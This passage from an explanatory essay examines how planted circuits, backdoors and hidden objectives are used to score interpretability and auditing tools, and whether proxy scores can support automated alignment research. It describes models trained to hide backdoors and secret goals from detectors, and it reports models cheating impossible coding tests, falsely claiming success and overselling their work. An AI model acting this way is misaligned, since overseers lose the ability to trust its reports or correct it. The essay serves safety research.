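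Gupta and colleagues scored methods by AUROC, which can also overstate how well a method recovers a circuit. If the four planted edges ranked 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 10th, the AUROC would be 0.984, but recovering the whole circuit would mean including six wrong edges.

For models without a planted circuit, researchers often measure faithfulness instead. They disable everything outside the returned circuit and check whether the model still does the task. Edge recovery and faithfulness can disagree in either direction:

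- If the missing fourth edge carries the result to the output, the returned circuit can't do the task at all, although its recall is 0.75.
- If the missing edge matters only for a rare kind of input, the circuit may pass nearly every test.
- A method that returns all 100 edges is perfectly faithful, with a precision of 0.04.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to reconstruct the original program from compiled weights. It reproduced the program exactly in over 30% of cases, but over 70% of its programs behaved the same as the original. Scoring by exact match would reject many working programs, while scoring by output would accept programs that work differently from the model they are meant to explain. Researchers have to choose one of these scores before starting a search.

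Gupta and colleagues compared five discovery methods on 16 of their models. ACDC, which tests edges by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the model's parts. The two had performed about equally in an earlier comparison on circuits that people had worked out by hand. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, did poorly, although a refined version matched ACDC.

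The way the circuits were planted may have affected that ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until they passed every swap test. Small gradients would handicap methods that rely on them. The labels are also slightly less certain than those of the compiled models. When the team replaced a part's activations with their average, only parts inside the circuit mattered, but when they replaced them with zeros, some parts outside it mattered too. They suggest that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but add that researchers widely consider the zero test unreliable.

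### Planted backdoors

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, and then does something users would not expect. Researchers who plant a backdoor know which inputs contain the trigger, so a program can score a detector without an LLM judge.

A detector's score depends heavily on how researchers planted the backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on three kinds of backdoor in language models. With a simple trigger that the model had learned well, detectors that look for unusual activations all exceeded an AUROC of 0.94. They did worse on a trigger that depended on context. The third model was also trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, which weakened all of them even though the backdoor still worked perfectly. The paper's own method stayed near-perfect on all three.

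*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) looked for one signal common to many backdoors. In four models, the best single sparse autoencoder feature detected triggered behavior with AUROCs of 0.780 to 0.868 across backdoors that caused refusals, jailbreaks and other changes. The paper interprets this as evidence that triggered behavior has a recurring internal signature. The features also control the behavior, which supports that interpretation, but all the tested backdoors were planted, so the signature might come partly from the planting.

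Finding the trigger without being told which inputs contain it is harder. *ToxScreen* (2026) tries the tokens in a model's vocabulary and ranks them by how often they elicit the bad behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Most of the candidates that elicited the behavior at least 30% of the time were other tokens that worked like ordinary jailbreaks.

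A hit therefore shows that the model can be made to misbehave, but not that somebody planted a trigger. Within the benchmark, a program can compare the candidate with the planted string to settle whether it was planted, but someone who downloads a suspicious model has no such string.

### Hidden objectives

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and other groups try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model they had trained to exploit reward models' preferences and conceal that it did so. Three of the four teams found the objective. Human teams are poor evaluators for a search, though, because a team can't play again once it has learned the answer.

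*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. The researchers planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of faking solutions to impossible coding problems. They planted each behavior in some models by training on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed it, and in others by training on 40,000 invented documents that described it. These models often confessed when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to, either with examples of good concealment alone or with KTO, a stronger method that also penalized confessions.

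The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and makes ten final guesses, and an LLM classifier decides whether any of them matches the planted behavior. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model writes many varied openings, and the audited model continues them as plain text, outside the chat format. A tool that steers the model's activations towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

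The planted answer is certain, but the score depends on a classifier and treats a guess as wrong if it names a real flaw that the original model already had. Allowing ten guesses also makes success too easy for a search that can learn the list of behaviors. A program that always named the same ten of the 14 would succeed on 40 of the 56 models, or 71%, without examining any of them. The evaluator would need behaviors that the search had never seen.

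The best tool's success also depended on how the secret was planted. On models trained on documents, it reached 86.6% with the milder concealment training and 82.6% with KTO. On models trained on conversations, it helped much less, and with KTO no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The tool, which makes a model continue plain text, works best on models that learned their secret from plain text. A search that maximized the average over all 56 models would still favor it.

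### Traces of the planting

Sometimes a tool can find the planted behavior just by finding out what the model last trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how easy this can be:

1. Run the planted model and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text.
2. Subtract the original's activations from the planted model's on the first five tokens, and average the differences.
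3. Translate the average difference into words, or add it to the planted model's activations and read what the model writes.

For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary" and "masterful", although the web text was unrelated to food. An AI agent given these results and up to five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 planted models. The best agent without the results was allowed 50 questions and identified it for 39%.

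Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. The training examples all share a subject, so a model can do slightly better by representing that subject all the time. A search that rewarded naming the planted behavior could therefore produce an excellent detector of recent, narrow training, but that detector would be of little help to a developer whose model had picked up a bad habit from millions of varied examples.

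In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the planting method matters. They planted each of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, by seven methods, and tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They tried four tools for reading activations. The gap between the easiest and hardest versions of a quirk was usually large, and the ranking of the methods varied by quirk and tool. Retraining with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance in training doesn't explain the spread.

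The planting can also damage a model in ways that affect the tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 published models with planted decision rules. The models' chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and the naturalness of their written reasoning to 47%. After the models were retrained with a gentler method, the logit lens, a common tool that turns activations into likely next words, improved most on those that recovered the most general ability.

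### Evidence on transfer

None of these studies scored a tool on both planted misbehavior and misbehavior that arose on its own. Doing so would require natural cases with known answers, and researchers plant misbehavior because they lack such cases.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Gupta and colleagues checked how ACDC behaved on 11 tasks and found that their trained circuits resembled naturally trained transformers more closely than compiled ones did, but the models were tiny and each did a single task. For larger models, Minder and colleagues found that broad training of the kind that produces chatbots left little or no readable trace, so their 91% success rate is weak evidence about habits acquired that way.

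Szablewski and colleagues came closest to imitating how models acquire quirks naturally. They edited the data for one stage of an open model's original training, so that it learned the quirk along with everything else. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 10.8% of the time in these models, compared with an average of 41.1% across all the planting methods. If real misbehavior enters models in a similar way, most published success rates are too high. The size of the drop may not carry over to larger models or harmful behavior, since the quirks were harmless and the models had only about a billion parameters.

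### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it guards against | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many planting methods | A tool that suits one method | More models to train and match, and more audits per candidate |
| Hidden planting methods | A search that learns the marks of known methods | Fresh methods as old ones wear out, and results that outsiders can't repeat at once |
| Held-out model families | A tool that suits one base model | Planting everything again and rebuilding some tools |
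| Unrelated data in the training | Traces of a narrow subject | Sometimes a weaker quirk or less natural reasoning |

Szablewski and colleagues recommend using many planting methods, and AuditBench already uses four combinations. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per model, or 896 per tool, so a search over 1,000 tools would need nearly 900,000 audits. Someone must also decide how to combine the scores. An average rewards tools that do very well on the easy models, while the worst-case score may be close to zero for every tool, which would leave the search with little basis for choosing between them.

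Hidden planting methods become less useful with repeated use, like any hidden test, so the researchers would have to keep inventing new ones. Holding out a model family is simpler, and it can reveal that a result depends on the model. When Szablewski and colleagues planted their quirks in Gemma as well as OLMo, the ranking of methods stayed largely the same for Italian food but changed for cake baking. However, tools such as sparse autoencoders must be retrained for each new model.

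Studies disagree about the effect of mixing in unrelated training data. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones greatly reduced the traces, though one model then learned its false facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues mixed the two in equal amounts and found no consistent effect. In their eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about as hard in four. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data because it made the model's written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons.

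Two other remedies take few resources. Szablewski and colleagues trained a clean model from a different family on a planted model's replies, which gave it the quirk without the original training data. Activation oracles then succeeded only 16.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues averaged a planted model's weights with the original model's. In one model with a planted age bias in medical advice, keeping 80% of the weight change left the bias at full strength and made the model more like the original, but keeping 60% or less made the bias too weak to count.

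Both remedies aim at realism, which researchers can measure only indirectly. Wang and colleagues compare a planted model with its original on knowledge, chat quality, written reasoning and activations, and warn that Goodhart's law may apply to these measures too. The measures also don't consistently predict how hard a planted behavior is to uncover. Among models with a planted racial bias, those that kept more medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, but among models with a planted gender bias, those that kept more chat quality revealed less.

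## Whether automated alignment research needs exact scores

The agents that worked on ten alignment failures had only proxy scores to go by, and most of their gains still held up on new tests. Proxy scores can therefore guide useful research. It is less clear that they can support the conclusion a developer eventually needs, which is that a new and more capable model is safe to deploy. One argument that they can't has five premises:

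1. A search is only as trustworthy as its evaluator.
2. Researchers can't safely measure the target, which is how a capable model behaves where failure would be serious.
3. They therefore have to optimize proxies.
4. Optimization concentrates the remaining errors where the checks miss them.
5. Trial and error can't correct mistakes that surface only after deployment.

If all five are true, a large automated research program could produce convincing evidence that a dangerous model is safe. Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) make most of this case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They assume the AI agents doing the research are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal), so their argument doesn't depend on sabotage.

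### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. They take the spectrum from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who also worked on the weak-to-strong search. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or coding an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts agree on whether the result is right. Leike's examples of fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria, include deciding which of two replies is less offensive and whether anyone came to harm during an AI agent's long series of actions (*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

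Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Most people can tell whether a photo contains a bus, although few could write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically wrong. Asking more people averages out random mistakes, but not the ones they tend to share. Deciding how much a proxy result reveals about the target is one of these tasks, so researchers have to estimate the meaning gap with the least reliable kind of judgement.

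The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can judge it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Number go up" | Whether a metric improved | Lowering a model's rate of flattery |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions, mathematics | Showing that training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave more widely |
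| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Working out which dangers to plan for |

An idea's place in the table doesn't depend on how hard it was to think of. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. He thinks people have judged normal science well, and fields such as philosophy, where disagreements persist, much less well. He expects most empirical alignment research to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics. If AI systems could do large amounts of it, researchers could use them to test better ways of judging conceptual work. On this view, much alignment research doesn't need an exact score, just as biology doesn't.

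Leike also says in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. Pfau replied that nobody can separate these decisions from the rest of the work. An agent that writes the code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, so a long crisp task contains many small judgements, too many for people to double-check. Both could be right. Choosing a judge for a jailbreak study might take five minutes, but that choice can determine which of two models looks safer.

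### Measuring the target

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about its effects on patients, while testing it on patients is informative but may kill them. The most direct test of an alignment method for a superhuman system would be to release the system and see whether it causes a catastrophe, which would be irresponsible.

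Research on AI capabilities advances quickly even though it also relies on misleading proxies. *Benchmarking real work* argues that benchmarks favor tasks on which a model can improve its score step by step, and so tend to overstate what models can do. But customers will tell a company if its model does well on benchmarks and badly at real work.

Griffin gives the example of a system that tries to make money. Its developer could test it with a virtual trading account, then with a real one, and then by letting it try to raise a company's value. Each test is more direct and riskier than the last, but even a reckless company would probably survive several attempts. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's essay adds that capability researchers can ultimately check their work against revenue, while alignment researchers have only fallible human judgement.

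A proxy is much less dangerous when researchers can easily check the result against the target soon afterwards, as Google did when it measured AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule on real machines.

Leike answers that alignment researchers have a nearer target than superintelligence. They need a model that they can trust, that is as good at alignment research as they are, and whose work they can still read. Carlsmith calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike. If people could have worked out how to align a superintelligence, such a model could do it too, and faster.

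Leike also lists areas where researchers have already made progress measurable. They can score weak-to-strong methods by how much of the performance gap they recover, released models by automated audits, and safeguards against untrustworthy models by automated attacks. He describes the audits as very imperfect but the best alignment metric available. In other areas, he suggests writing a scoring guide, optimizing it and repairing it until it is hard to exploit.

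These scores measure today's models in test situations, so they don't refute the premise that the target is out of reach, though they may make that premise less important. Evidence from one model will mostly apply to the next if each new model behaves much like the last, but it may not if capabilities jump. Griffin says the disagreement may depend on this point. One reader of his note expects continuity because AI companies now release models more often, with smaller gaps between them. No current score can confirm that forecast.

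### The work of designing evaluations

Wen and colleagues accept that automated research needs something to optimize. They call a problem outcome-gradable if a program can score the result, and conclude from the weak-to-strong search that automated research on such problems is "already practical". In their view, the main bottleneck is shifting from inventing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize against without overfitting. They also hope a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with problems whose outcomes nobody can grade.

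The search supports the claim about practicality, at least for small models and a task with known answers. It only weakly supports the wider hope, because the method the team tried on a production model produced no clear gain. Wen and colleagues also note that even when outcomes can be graded, production use adds fuzzier criteria, such as whether a method runs efficiently on the hardware and fits the existing systems.

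Designing an evaluation is also a fuzzy task, and the agents' unforeseen tricks show how easily it can go wrong. A cap set evaluator is finished once its definition is correct, but people have to keep repairing a proxy as the search finds loopholes, so they still do much of the judging that the score was supposed to automate.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over this work too, inventing their own metrics and then optimizing them. A flaw in one metric would affect every study that used it.

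### Errors that pass review

Training agents on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose agents write 1,000 papers. Reviewers would catch the flaws in 180 of them and miss the flaws in another 20. They accept 820 papers, of which 2.4% are flawed. Now suppose further training removes nine in ten of the flaws that reviewers catch and none of those they miss:

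| | Rejected | Accepted | Flawed papers accepted | Flawed share of accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 180 | 820 | 20 | 2.4% |
| After training | 18 | 982 | 20 | 2.0% |
| After training that also hides one in ten of the removed flaws | 18 | 982 | 36 | 3.7% |

In both cases, the agents seem to the reviewers to have improved tenfold. But the accepted papers are barely more reliable than before in the first case, and less reliable in the second. An exact check would reject every paper with a flaw in the checked property, so neither case could arise.

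Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect AI-written research to contain errors that people miss. Agents may make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to a model that researchers are testing it for scheming. They may also write more than anyone can read carefully, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Current models misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), describes AI systems that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger or harder tasks. Because people caught these cases, they show that errors are common but not how many get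 past a careful reader. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many are still fairly easy to catch.

The evidence for concentration is strongest for automated checks. After attackers had optimized against one jailbreak judge, people disagreed with 78% of its "harmful" labels. Nobody has shown a comparable effect for expert reviewers of alignment research, so applying the premise to them is a judgement call, though a reasonable one.

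### Correct papers and a wrong conclusion

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine many results into what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the model isn't scheming. They argue that this estimate can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is correct. In their example, agents write ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do.

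Suppose the developer starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and each paper doubles the odds against it. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the probability stays at 50%. The overall probability is then

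0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051.

The new estimate is about 5%, roughly 50 times the first. Another hundred papers based on the same theory couldn't bring it below 5%. Independent evidence about the theory could lower it, but the developer has to notice the shared assumption first.

The shared assumptions may come from the reviewers, the methods, or the agents, which have the same weights and training data. Some are easy to see, as when two papers use the same interpretability tool. Others are not, and a single new fact can undermine many papers at once. For example, if a model learned to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't would become doubtful.

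Exact scores for individual studies wouldn't solve this problem. Even if a program confirmed every calculation in all ten papers, the combined estimate would still be too confident. An exact score would solve it only if it evaluated the safety claim itself.

Li (2026) makes a related point in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, arguing that "validation does not determine claim level". He recommends reporting every result with both the claim the evidence supports and the stronger claim it doesn't. For the weak-to-strong search, the evidence supports the claim that a method recovered nearly all of the gap on one chat dataset, but not the claim that it would let people supervise a superhuman model.

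### Mistakes that surface too late

Science often recovers from bad judgement. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues note that such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. Correction can also come too late. According to Carlsmith, a company can try again after a failed training run, but may not get another chance if it relies on a flawed argument that a dangerous model is safe.

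Trial and error has worked for failures that show up early. Leike writes that several of the first models trained heavily by reinforcement learning worried him because they cheated on tests or lied often. During 2025, Anthropic's models improved markedly on its automated audits, from Claude Opus 4 in May to Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Leike credits simple changes to the training data and says other evidence, such as fixed tests and users' impressions, agrees with the audits.

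Leike also says that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still understand what the models did. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

People disagree about how much warning there would be before a catastrophe. Developers can correct dangerous behavior as they go if it first appears in mild forms that audits can find. But if a model behaves well until it is capable of serious harm, earlier successes are weak evidence of how it will behave then. The evidence from 2025 doesn't distinguish these cases, because visible failures should shrink in both.

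### Scores as filters

There is strong evidence that a search is only as trustworthy as its evaluator. In the control runs on single alignment benchmarks, the winning methods barely improved results on other tests of the same behavior. But this matters less if researchers use the score only to choose which ideas to look at, then read and test those ideas before believing them.

This reply holds only if checking is easier than inventing. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said this is true of many tasks, including alignment research. He now suggests letting models try many things, even ones a researcher with good taste would skip, then filtering the findings and having models replicate the most interesting ones many times. Wen and colleagues also found their agents' methods easier to check than to invent.

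Reading a method can also reveal things that are not apparent from its score. Herrmann and Pallez read FunSearch's bin-packing rule and worked out why it does badly on short problems, which they could not have learned from its score. Similarly, someone reading the weak-to-strong agents' code would see that running the programs makes no use of the weak teacher, although the score rewarded doing so.

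Reading the search's result is less useful when that result is a method for training a model. The method may be a page long, but the trained model has billions of weights that nobody can read. A researcher could spot a method that uses conversations copied from a test, but she couldn't tell from a sensible-looking method whether the resulting model is honest everywhere or only when it recognizes a test.

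Readers also don't see what a filter rejects. For example, a reader who saw only the ten autoencoders with the best reconstruction would probably never learn of the Matryoshka designs.

### Too many methods, or too strange

Reading each of the 1,601 methods from the search over ten failures for an hour would take one person about 40 working weeks. Reading only the top ten for each failure would take 100 hours. Reading a million methods would take about 500 years of work, so people would depend almost entirely on the filter.

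A large search also fills the shortlist with the methods that the score overrates most. If one method in 100,000 gets a perfect score by exploiting a loophole, a search of a million methods will turn up about ten, enough to fill the top ten places. A careful reader can repair the evaluator and run the search again, but only if she recognizes the loophole.

The time people have for reading also shrinks as automation grows. In the 2023 AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said he would want to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research to multiply its output. At 99.9%, if the tasks took equal time, a project that once took 1,000 hours would get one hour of human attention.

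Researchers could ask an agent to pick out the most important papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that this means trusting the agent's judgement of what matters. They suggest having an agent write a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found, and scoring those studies by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could read the new studies more easily, but the score would reward repeating the original errors as well as the findings. Replication protects against chance results, but it has a similar limit because copies of one model may repeat the same misinterpretation.

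The strangeness of methods invented by AI agents is not yet a serious problem. Wen and colleagues call one of their agents' methods, Overlap Density, alien. It ranks training examples using four signals, including whether similar examples have the same label and whether the weak teacher was moderately unsure, then trains on the top half. People might not have thought of that combination, but a specialist can follow every step.

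Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for outcomes will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and suggest also training agents to make their work easy to follow. But a reader's judgment of clarity is another proxy, and optimizing it could produce clear but wrong explanations, which readers were supposed to catch.

### Measuring the reviewers

Nobody knows what share of serious errors in AI-written alignment research human reviewers miss, and much of the disagreement depends on it. Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. both propose experiments that could estimate this share for tasks with known answers.

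Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then asking physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the model's help. Researchers could also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with help from agents. They also suggest using finished research projects that a model hasn't seen, and tasks that an expert can judge but a novice can't.

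A program could score such experiments by counting the hidden errors found. As with other planted answers, these errors may differ from the ones agents make unprompted. The experiments would be hardest to run on conceptual research, where people often disagree about what counts as an error.

Leike reports that his team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on methods for supervising hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to improve.
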